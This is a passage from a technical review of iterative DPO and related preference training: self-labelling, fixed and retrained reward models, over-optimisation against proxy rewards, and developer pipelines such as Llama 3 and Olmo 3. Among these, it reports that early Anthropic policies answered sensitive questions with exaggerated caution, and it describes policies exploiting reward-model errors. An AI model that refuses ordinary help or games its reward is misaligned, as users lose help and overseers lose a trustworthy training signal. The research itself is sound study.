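*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the implicit reward both to select among outside labels and to make new ones. The first of its three rounds is ordinary DPO. In the later rounds, SeRA keeps the 70% of original pairs with the largest margins, where the margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. It replaces the other 30% with new pairs that the policy generates and labels. Pairs on which the implicit reward contradicts the recorded label have negative margins, so SeRA discards them first.

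The reference moves every round here too. In the third round, however, the score blends the two latest changes,

$$0.7 \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + 0.3 \log \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

and the second term comes entirely from the original labels. The retained pairs and this blend both tie the later rounds to outside judgements.

On AlpacaEval prompts, with Claude 3 as judge, SeRA with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) beat an older OpenAI model 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for an iterative DPO baseline. With Mistral-7B, the two methods scored about the same against that opponent (93.4% and 93.2%), which was too weak to show a difference between them, and against GPT-4 Turbo (19.5% and 19.7%). Adding more self-labelled pairs, twice as many as the original dataset held, raised Mistral-7B's score against GPT-4 Turbo to 27.3%. TinyLlama did slightly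 worse when the original dataset was tripled in size than when it was doubled.

Two further datasets show how much comes from filtering and how much from self-labelling. The figures are TinyLlama's win rates.

| Method | Anthropic dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| New pairs with an explicit labeller | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| SeRA, filtering only | 65.4 | 61.0 |
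| SeRA, filtering and new pairs | 66.1 | 62.7 |

On the dialogue data, filtering added 2.4 points over iterative DPO, and the new pairs added only another 0.7. On summaries, the two contributed about equally. SeRA's lead over DPO also widened when Ko and colleagues swapped 20% or 40% of the labels at random. An implicit reward that has learned the general pattern can be used to detect labels that break it, and filtering removes this bad information without having to generate new information. But it would also discard correct labels that contradict an error shared by most of the data, and the policy would need those labels to unlearn the error.

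### Softer labels where successive policies disagree

Hard self-labels are riskiest when two responses are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, try to detect such cases by comparing the latest policy's ranking of five responses to each prompt with the previous policy's. They score the agreement from 0, if one ranking reverses the other, to 1, if the two are identical, and average the scores over all prompts to get a consistency rate $C$. The loss gives weight $C$ to the policy's own label and $1 - C$ to the opposite one. Unlike the loss with hard labels, this loss has a minimum, which it reaches when the policy gives its chosen response a probability $C$ of winning.

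Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for five self-labelled rounds. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard self-labels | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

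With hard labels, the model improved slightly in round one, but it had lost that gain by round three and ended almost 12 points below its starting level. CREAM peaked in round three and then fell by only a point. Simpler restraints also helped. After two rounds, softening the labels by a fixed amount scored 81.3, and penalising large margins scored 81.8.

Hard self-labels cut the accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker model, from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, whereas CREAM raised it to 50.5%. CREAM prevented the decline but couldn't supply knowledge that the model lacked. An external reward model that also had access to the tasks' correct answers raised accuracy to 59.4%.

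Unlike DICE, this experiment started from a policy that had learned from 3,400 example conversations and no preference pairs. The policy's first "implicit reward", the log-ratio to the original Llama-3, therefore measured which responses the examples had made more likely. The loop added no outside preferences later. The steep decline suggests that running the loop without outside preferences is risky, but a policy that starts from human labels may take longer to decline.

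Wang and colleagues report a consistency rate of 0.39 in CREAM's first round, and any rate below one half makes the loss favour the response that the policy ranked *lower*. Accuracy still rose in that round, but the gain can't be due to CREAM identifying reliable labels and reinforcing them. The low rate may be partly an artefact, since in that round they compared the log-ratio with the original model's log-probability. The ratio already subtracts that log-probability, which tends to make the two rankings disagree.

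In later rounds the rate was between 0.81 and 0.92. High agreement between successive policies shows that a judgement is stable, but not that it is right. In the earlier example with three responses, the 90% policy and its successor would agree completely that $y_3$ is best. CREAM can reduce the effect of errors that fluctuate from round to round, but it does not detect consistent errors. Wang and colleagues found that even CREAM's ranking accuracy did not exceed 70%.

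### Why self-labelling helps before it stalls

Self-made labels contain no new information about preferences, yet they improve the policy. Part of the gain comes from outside information, such as DICE's length penalty and the original preference pairs that both DICE and SeRA use. The rest can come from fuller use of what the policy has already learned.

DPO's target is a compromise between reward and staying close to the reference, but benchmarks measure only answer quality. A policy that ranks responses correctly can therefore score higher by moving further from the reference in the same direction. The 1% policy from the earlier example, which was already optimal under the KL penalty, writes the best response, $y_1$, 89% of the time. One exact round of self-labelling with a moving reference raises that to 98% and the average true reward from 0.036 to 0.056. The most any policy could reach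 is 0.059, so later rounds can add little.

Applied to the 90% policy, the same step makes $y_3$ near-certain and removes what little reward the policy had. Over many prompts, self-labelling helps where the policy's ranking is right and hurts where it is wrong. The gains may also come sooner than the harm. Good responses that are already common reach their ceiling almost at once, but a bad response might start with a probability of 0.1% and a reward that mistakenly exceeds the best response's by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, its odds would grow 2.7-fold per round, so it would make up about 0.7% of the output after two rounds and 13% after five. This would produce an early gain, a plateau and then an accelerating decline, which is roughly the shape of the hard-label results from Wang and colleagues. This is only one possible explanation, since hard labels and imperfect training also play a part.

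Fresh samples also matter. More training on the original pairs pushes the policy further in the same direction, but it worked less well than DICE. It gained about four points for Llama-3 and less than one for Zephyr, which then collapsed. Labelling the policy's own responses applies the learned ranking to responses the policy is now likely to give, including mistakes that the original pairs never contained.

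Self-labelling can also improve a model without using any preferences. Fu and colleagues analyse self-labelling by log-probability, which makes a model more confident in its own most likely answer. In the earlier example with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, suppose that the last two responses begin with the same word. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, picks that shared word because it has 60% of the probability, and so misses the most likely response. One round of this labelling raises the most likely response to 92%, and greedy decoding then finds it. Wang and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, so some of their early gains may come from this effect. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round may not be enough. In the worst case, if the number of training pairs is no larger than one divided by the probability of the model's favourite response, the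 model stays unsure on a constant share of prompts whatever algorithm it uses. The gain could therefore be spread over several rounds.

Sharpening also reduces the variety of outputs that later rounds depend on. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports four rounds of training with the IPO loss in a system for absorbing new knowledge, and counts the distinct outputs in 100 samples. The experiment doesn't test the implicit reward as a labeller, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of two reward designs lost variety faster. But all four configurations produced fewer distinct outputs in round four than in round two. In one, the count fell from 82 to 5 while accuracy stayed between 33% and 37%, so the loss couldn't have been detected from the benchmark score alone. When so little variety is left, even accurate outside labels can correct little, because most pairs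 contain the same response twice.

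## Experiments with a separate reward model, fixed or retrained each round

A policy that labels its own samples can only reuse preferences it has already learned, whereas a separate reward model can add new ones, since it may have been trained on comparisons that the policy never saw. But a fixed reward model repeats its mistakes every round, while the responses it scores move further from those in its training data. Retraining it on the latest responses can correct those mistakes only if the new labels come from a more reliable source.

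### A fixed reward model as labeller

Dong and colleagues trained two labellers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a broad mix of public preference datasets. The scoring version rates each response separately. The pairwise version takes both responses as input and predicts which is better, so it can also represent cyclic preferences. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the pairwise version picked the better response 95% of the time and the scoring version 86%. On the difficult chat pairs, both were right only about 65% of the time. Even a small labeller can be useful. Dong and colleagues cite a project in which a labeller with only 0.4 billion parameters guided iterative training to a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

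A fixed labeller's weaknesses show most clearly in response length. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, using a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. The first round used existing responses from Nectar, a ranked dataset. In later rounds, the policy wrote both responses, and each round used the previous policy as its reference. The last column shows scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a chat test.

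| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on first-round data | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with length penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Without a length penalty, the responses grew to about 5,600 characters by round three, nearly three times as long as the GPT-4 responses they were compared with. Correcting for length lowered the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points. On Arena-Hard, the model scored lower after three rounds than after one.

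The penalty changes the loss on a pair to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

with lengths in tokens and $\alpha = 0.02$. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the extra term adds 2 to the margin. The loss then behaves as if the policy already gave the winner an 88% chance when the two implicit rewards are equal, so training has little reason to widen the gap. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 2 and training pushes harder. Liu and colleagues applied the penalty from round two onwards, which kept responses at about 2,000 characters.

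Even with the penalty, the last two rounds added 21 points on AlpacaEval and nothing on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 judges both benchmarks, so the prompts probably explain the difference. Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems, and the model also got worse at grade-school mathematics, from 72.0% correct before training to 65.8% after round three. GPT-4 also produced the Nectar rankings that the labeller learned from, so a higher AlpacaEval score partly means closer agreement with GPT-4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge using GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgement.

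The fixed labeller still offered a useful training signal after three rounds, since it could pick out responses that were better, by GPT-4's standard, than the policy's usual output. When Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses from the final model and kept the one the labeller ranked highest, the length-controlled win rate rose from 50.5% to 58.7%. With 64 samples, it reached 61.6%.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, 2025) ran iterative DPO with a fixed labeller as a baseline. The labeller was an 8-billion-parameter model whose RewardBench scores match those of Dong and colleagues' scoring version in every category. Over three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 23.1 to 33.6, then 43.4 and 47.2. A single round on all the prompts reached 44.3. Rashidinejad and Tian also found little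 benefit from dividing the prompts across three rounds. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, nearly all the gain from an explicit labeller came in the first round.

Response length did not cause the slowdown in the baseline run. For each prompt, Shi, Huang and colleagues chose the shortest response with an above-average score as the winner, and the policy's average response became slightly shorter each round after the first. Gains also do not always shrink from round to round. In the same experiment, SPPO, a method that trains the policy to match estimated win rates, gained 1.6 points in round two and 5.4 in round three.

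### Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses

Wolf and colleagues ran the main controlled test of a retrained reward model. They trained the policy with PPO rather than DPO, so their results apply to iterative DPO only by analogy.

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward model had 70 million in most runs and 160 million in others. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the latest policy's pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a new proxy learned from the labels, and PPO optimised the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by just 0.02, which did little to restrain the policy. Wolf and colleagues measured proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions and used eight random seeds for every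 setting except one, which had four.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model and trained against a refreshed proxy kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gold score also improved by less each time, and most methods gained little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

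This improvement could come from having more labels or from having newer ones, because a proxy trained on all the labels so far has 4,000 by round four. Two settings help to separate these explanations. In one, each proxy was trained on only the newest 1,000 labels. In the other, it was trained on a sample from all the rounds so far, the size of a single round. Both settings prevented the collapse without giving the proxy more labels than it had in the first round. Labelling the policy's newer responses therefore helped even without a larger training set.

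Pooling all the labels worked best, with the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. This fits the earlier example with three responses, in which training on the newest batch alone let an overrated response return after older labels had corrected it. Having more labels probably helped too, since Gao and colleagues had found that larger label sets reduce over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 pairs written by the starting policy alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of pooling's advantage came from the number of labels. The first round may also have been unusually easy to improve on, because it used only 1,000 labels, and Gao and colleagues' proxies hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000.

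Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because optimisation favours them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the distributions moved closer during training and then apart at high divergence, and this happened fastest in the first round. In round four, proxies trained only on the newest labels kept the distributions close throughout, but pooling labels still led to higher gold scores. Matching distributions do not guarantee that a proxy agrees with the gold model, because two reward models can produce the same distribution while scoring individual responses differently.

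Combining old and new proxy reward models worked less well than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging either the scores or the network weights of all the proxies so far did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data by round four.

Some of this should carry over to iterative DPO with an explicit labeller. In both cases, a reward model that has learned from the policy's current responses should judge them more accurately. But PPO scores every response generated during training, which gives the policy many chances to exploit errors in the reward model. Iterative DPO scores only one batch per round, so its policy may exploit the labeller's errors more slowly. A better labeller also cannot correct rewards that DPO wrongly raises for responses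 outside the batch until a later batch contains those responses.

Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated retraining would converge to a reward model that another round would leave unchanged. An existing theorem guarantees this under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the policy's outputs. They note that PPO generally violates this condition. DPO with a small $\beta$ would also have trouble meeting it, because at $\beta = 0.1$, raising one response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 148 at the exact optimum.

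### Retraining without an outside judge

Mutual-Taught, a method from Shi, Huang and colleagues, uses DPO, but no gold model or person labels the new pairs. It first trains the policy on pairs labelled by the original reward model. The old and new policies then answer a separate set of prompts, and the method labels the new policy's response as better. It discards pairs in which the current reward model scores the old response much higher. The reward model learns from the remaining pairs, mixed with some of its own earlier labels, and then labels the data for the next policy round.

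The label in each new pair depends only on which policy wrote the response. Before any filtering, if two responses $a$ and $b$ appear together, the chance that $a$ has the winning label is

$$\frac{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_{t-1}(b)}{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_{t-1}(b) + \pi_t(b)\,\pi_{t-1}(a)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_{t-1}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_t(b)}{\pi_{t-1}(b)}\Big).$$

The reward that best fits these labels is therefore $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$, which is the policy's implicit reward from the latest round divided by $\beta$. If DPO had reproduced the old reward model's preferences exactly, the new reward model would rank responses as the old one did, but with larger gaps between their rewards. The new pairs add no outside information about preferences.

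They can also strengthen an error. Suppose a round of training moves the policy from the reference in the earlier example, which writes $y_3$ 1% of the time, to the 90% policy. In pairs of $y_1$ and $y_3$, the new label would favour $y_3$ 99.8% of the time, whereas people would prefer it 48.5% of the time. The filter would not catch this if the old reward model also overrated $y_3$.

Nevertheless, Mutual-Taught scored higher than the baseline with a fixed reward model. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

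| Labeller | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 23.1 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| Reward model retrained after round 1 | 23.1 | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |

Retraining can't explain the whole difference. Mutual-Taught was already almost five points ahead after round one, before its reward model had changed. In each round, it saved several versions of the policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Shi, Huang and colleagues also lowered the baseline's learning rate because its last round had gone badly at a higher rate.

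In a test that better isolates the labeller's effect, Shi, Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a single round of DPO on pairs labelled by the original reward model, one retrained once, or one retrained twice. The resulting scores were 42.0, 45.5 and 46.8, respectively. The retrained models were therefore better labellers by GPT-4's standard, even for a policy that had played no part in their training. Some of the gain may have come from a preference for longer answers, since the raw win rate rose by eight points and the length-controlled win rate by five.

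The reward model's gains came from the comparisons between policies. When Shi, Huang and colleagues retrained it only on its own earlier labels, the final policy scored 6.3 points lower, at about 47.8, which is close to the fixed-labeller baseline. One possible reason is that the policy generalises differently from the reward model, so the comparisons add information about good answers. On RewardBench, the reward model's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7% on reasoning but barely changed on chat and safety.

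The assumption that a newer policy is better holds only while training keeps improving the policy. When Shi, Huang and colleagues split the same policy-training prompts into four smaller rounds, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.7 in round one to 41.0 and then 44.9, but fell to 40.3 in round four. The reward model still scored the round-four policy's responses above its predecessor's in 57.7% of cases. This is over-optimisation, and another update would have labelled the worse policy's responses as winners. Their safeguard is to stop training when this win rate falls below 60%. It worked here, but they tested it on only one such decline.

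### Retraining with reference answers

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a reference answer can show that a response is wrong even if the reward model scores it highly. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and takes the lowest step score as the overall score. Each round, the policy wrote new solutions, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, marked each step using the reference answer. The reward model learned from these marks, and its scores then determined the pairs for the next round of DPO. Both the reference answers and DeepSeek-V3's marks came from outside the policy and the reward model.

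| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: problems solved, average of four tests | 56.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Reward model: error-detection score | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

The policy improved unevenly across tests. On one set of exam questions, accuracy fell slightly in the third round, while on a set of university-level science problems it rose by 5.5 points. The reward model improved mainly on easier problems. Its error-detection score rose from 66.4 to 83.8 on grade-school mathematics but barely changed on two sets of olympiad-level problems. On those two sets it also became worse at recognising correct solutions, which suggests that it was reporting errors too readily.

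Tu and colleagues did not train a policy with a frozen reward model for comparison, so the policy's gains could have come from fresh samples alone. They did compare successive reward models on the same policy's solutions, using each model's scores to weight a vote among 64 attempts. In each round, the vote was more accurate with the retrained model than with its predecessor, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on average. Reference answers determined which selections were correct, so this is more direct evidence of a better reward model than a GPT-4 win rate would be. But the gain was small, and selecting a final answer is different from labelling pairs for DPO.

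Reference answers can also correct a labeller's mistakes without retraining it. In a separate one-round experiment, Tu and colleagues targeted these mistakes directly: they took wrong solutions that the reward model had scored highly and used them as rejected responses. Average accuracy was 64.0%, a modest improvement on the 62.8% reached when the reward model alone chose the pairs.

Another of their experiments used no reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated solutions to 8,000 problems, and the winning responses were chosen by comparing their final answers with the reference answers. Six rounds of DPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems scored 47.7% and 48.8%.

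In this run, progress almost stopped after three rounds. A stale labeller can't have caused the slowdown, because the labels came from comparing final answers, which is as accurate in later rounds as in the first. Tu and colleagues then sampled more varied solutions, which brought further gains. A plateau in iterative DPO is therefore not enough evidence that the reward model needs retraining.

### Where each round starts

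Retraining the reward model may not help if the next round continues from a policy that has already over-optimised. Wolf and colleagues tried both restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model and continuing from the latest policy. The continued policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies whose reward models used past labels in the same way improved every round.

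Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, the same problem that made late correction hard in the example where $y_3$ reached 99.98% of the output.

As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the latest policy and that policy's starting point. The average gold score then improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting was the most reliable option, although it limits how far the policy can improve because it discards the training from previous rounds. Shi, Huang and colleagues also restarted both models when they repeated their procedure on the same data. They used the earlier models only to produce better training pairs, and both the policy and the reward model improved again.

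Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the choice of starting point with DPO itself. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism, by training it on 100 preference pairs. In every later round, the latest model wrote the preferred responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. No judge chose between them, so the setup imitates users who always prefer the newer model, even if the trait becomes extreme. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength and the responses' coherence.

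When each round continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional style increased across a wide range of settings, sometimes reaching the top of the scale. Cynicism about human nature increased moderately, while the tendency to give harmful advice hardly increased. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter in some runs. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or declined.

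Exact optimisation would have amplified the traits in both cases. By the same algebra as for Mutual-Taught, the preferences in these pairs correspond to a reward of $\log(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_0)$. The policy that fits them is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y \mid x)\,\Big(\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{start}}$ is both the starting point and the reference for the round. Suppose the latest model has doubled the odds of a superstitious answer relative to the original. At $\beta = 0.1$, an exact round would multiply the original odds by 1,024 after a restart, or by 2,048 if it continued from the latest model.

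Restarting probably worked because training was short. Each round made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs in most runs, so the model changed only a little from its starting point. These small changes added up when training continued from one round to the next, while restarting limited the total to one round's change. The only amplification among the restarted runs supports this explanation, because it occurred with a larger dataset and a learning rate that did not decay. It stopped after the second round. Restarting may therefore protect less well in full-scale training, where each round is much longer.

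Roe and colleagues always used the starting model as the reference too, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the starting model from that of the reference. Their evaluation also used only 12 prompts per trait and measured the traits, not general quality. The experiment is good evidence that small preferences can accumulate over rounds, but it doesn't test whether an accurate outside labeller would have stopped them from accumulating.

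Fu and Xue instead varied the reference, using their weighted average of earlier policies. They learn the weights from preference pairs, with a term that discourages relying on a single policy. The table shows win rates over the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4.1-nano, for different shares of deliberately swapped labels.

| Swapped labels | Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
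|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Previous policy | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| None | Merged policies | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | Previous policy | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 10% | Merged policies | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | Previous policy | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 30% | Merged policies | 53.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

With the previous policy as the reference, quality declined in round three only when some labels were swapped. This makes consistent errors in the labeller, which had seemed an equally good explanation, less likely to be the cause. With 10% of labels swapped, the score that the labelling reward model gave to the policy's responses also fell in the third round, from 0.621 to 0.589. If the policy had been exploiting that reward model, the score should have kept rising. The decline therefore looks more like a failure to learn from noisy labels than over-optimisation against the labeller.

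Merging also added almost seven points by round three when no labels were swapped, so protection from noise is only part of its benefit. With 10% of labels swapped, merging with learned weights reached 68.4 in round three, compared with 63.7 for a simple average of the policies.

### Responses that no round samples

A good response that the policy never writes is never labelled, so neither retraining the labeller nor restarting the policy helps the policy learn it. Xie and colleagues proved this for online DPO when a reward explains the preferences. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the result to preferences that no reward can explain. There may then be no best response, so the goal is a policy that no other policy can beat once the KL penalty is included.

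They study INPO, an iterative method that samples from its current policy, and construct a problem on which it makes no real progress. With a batch of $n$ samples per round, the policy stays at least a constant distance from the goal through round $T$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this allows about nine billion samples without progress, even though the labels follow the true preference probabilities. At $\beta = 0.1$, the condition fails with just two samples, so the result gives no reason for concern at that setting.

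Their remedy pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from a separate "explorer" policy, chosen to produce comparisons that the data cover poorly. It also adds a term that, unlike XPO's bonus, rewards the policy for keeping familiar responses (its own recent samples) likely. This term keeps the policy stable while it learns from the explorer's unfamiliar responses. Nan and colleagues prove that their method removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. In their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version called DENPO consistently outperformed the existing methods they tested with the same amount of computation.

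## What published training pipelines do

Developers who train models for release face the same choices as the experimenters above, but at a much higher cost. Their technical reports show which practices they thought worth paying for. The reports are weaker evidence that any one practice worked, because developers usually collect new responses, add labels, retrain the reward model and change the training settings in the same round.

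### Fresh human labels every week

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked with recent policies and chose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the whole collection and used reinforcement learning to train new policies against those models. It trained a new policy each round instead of continuing from the last one.

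Anthropic's reward models were least reliable on high-scoring responses, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a lack of such responses in the data. A policy trained for a high score produces many of them, so labelling its output adds them to the data. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's output less varied, so Anthropic collected labels on several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

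Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer responses help when the number of labels stays the same. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons used responses from Anthropic's early models. The second's used equal parts early responses, responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This agrees with what Wolf and colleagues later found in much smaller models, and here the labels came from people. But the two runs also used different prompts, and the best-of-several responses needed only one earlier reward model, so repeated retraining may not fully explain the result.

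Even after retraining, the reward model was less accurate on better responses, which are harder to tell apart. The final version agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% of the best-of-several pairs and 67% of pairs from the retrained policies.

More labels of the same kind could not remove the cause of some over-optimisation. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy. Crowdworkers had built the safety data by trying to provoke harmful responses and picking the *more* harmful of the two. The policies could therefore learn what to avoid, but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

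Meta collected human comparisons every week for *Llama 2* (2023), about 1.4 million in total. Annotators compared responses from two different model variants. Before each new round of policy training, Meta collected preferences on the latest models' output. Meta's stated reason is that a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of responses it has not seen, and each new policy produces different responses from the last.

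Meta trained five versions of the policy. In each round, the most recent model wrote several responses per prompt, the best available reward model picked one, and the policy learned to imitate it. After the fourth version, Meta followed this step with PPO. The third version had learned only from the second version's responses, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data and reports a considerable improvement, but gives no figures. Wolf and colleagues found a similar benefit from pooling past data, though they pooled labels for training the reward model rather than responses for the policy to imitate.

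### Six rounds of DPO in Llama 3

A year later, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human labels. Annotators compared responses from two different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the response they preferred. Meta trained a reward model on all the preferences collected so far. It then sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from the latest policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the *pretrained* model on these responses and other data, then applied DPO, mainly with the newest preference labels.

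In the earlier example with three responses, training on only the newest batch could let an overrated response return. Llama 3 had some protection against this, because a reward model trained on all the labels selected many of the responses used for fine-tuning. But restarting from the pretrained model did not erase every old error, because the fine-tuning data came from the previous policy. Picking the best of 30 responses can make an overrated response up to 30 times as common in those data.

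Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways. The first was to ignore formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response. These appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta had seen models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly, and suspected this conflict was the cause.

The second change was an imitation term with a weight of 0.2, meant to preserve formatting and stop preferred responses from losing probability. Its strength depends on whether it is summed or averaged over a response's tokens. With Meta's $\beta$ of 0.1, the summed term would push the preferred response's probability up at least twice as hard as the DPO loss does. Averaged over 284 tokens, the mean response length in Meta's preference data, the term would start out about 70 times weaker than the DPO loss.

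For both reward-model training and DPO, Meta also dropped pairs in which annotators only slightly preferred one response. Llama 2's results suggest why this might help, since its helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 81% of the clearest helpfulness comparisons but only 55% of the closest. For the fine-tuning data, Meta kept responses that scored in the reward model's top quarter or got full marks from a prompted Llama 3 model. The two methods often gave different results, and using both found more of the good responses than either did alone.

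Meta chose DPO because it needed less computing power than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The evidence for repeated labelling is less direct. Meta kept paying for new labels over six rounds, but it does not compare the pipeline with a single round or with a frozen reward model, so the benefit of each round is unknown.

One result from Llama 3 is relevant to outside information, although it concerns fine-tuning on code and not DPO. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own solutions did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran and tested the code, let the model revise solutions that failed, and kept only those that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

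### Labels from other models

Other developers were already running several rounds without new human labels in 2024. *MAP-Neo* (2024) used three rounds of iterative DPO, with reward models labelling the pairs. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO followed by three rounds of NVIDIA's own variant, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), mostly on synthetic pairs ranked by NVIDIA's own reward model. NVIDIA objected that DPO ignores how much better the preferred response is. If the reward model scores two responses 4.1 and 4.0, DPO still widens the gap between their implicit rewards and so suppresses a good response. RPO trains that gap to match the gap between the reward model's scores, much like the distillation method of Fisch and colleagues.

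The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses a single DPO stage, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o judges the fine-tuned model's responses against those of other models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), most pairs contain no response from the model in training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the preferred response, a 0.6-billion-parameter one writes the rejected response, and no judge compares them. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, adds about the same number of pairs judged by GPT-4.1, plus 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

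Ai2 tested these data sources separately on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The average covers nine benchmarks, one of which is AlpacaEval.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Previous Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and newer response models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
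| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Strong-weak Qwen3 pairs only | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Strong-weak pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 |

A better judge and better responses raised the chat score by 12 points but left the average unchanged. Ai2 suspects the responses had all become too good to differ much. Combining both kinds of pairs worked best, although one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, accounts for about two thirds of the gain over strong-weak pairs alone.

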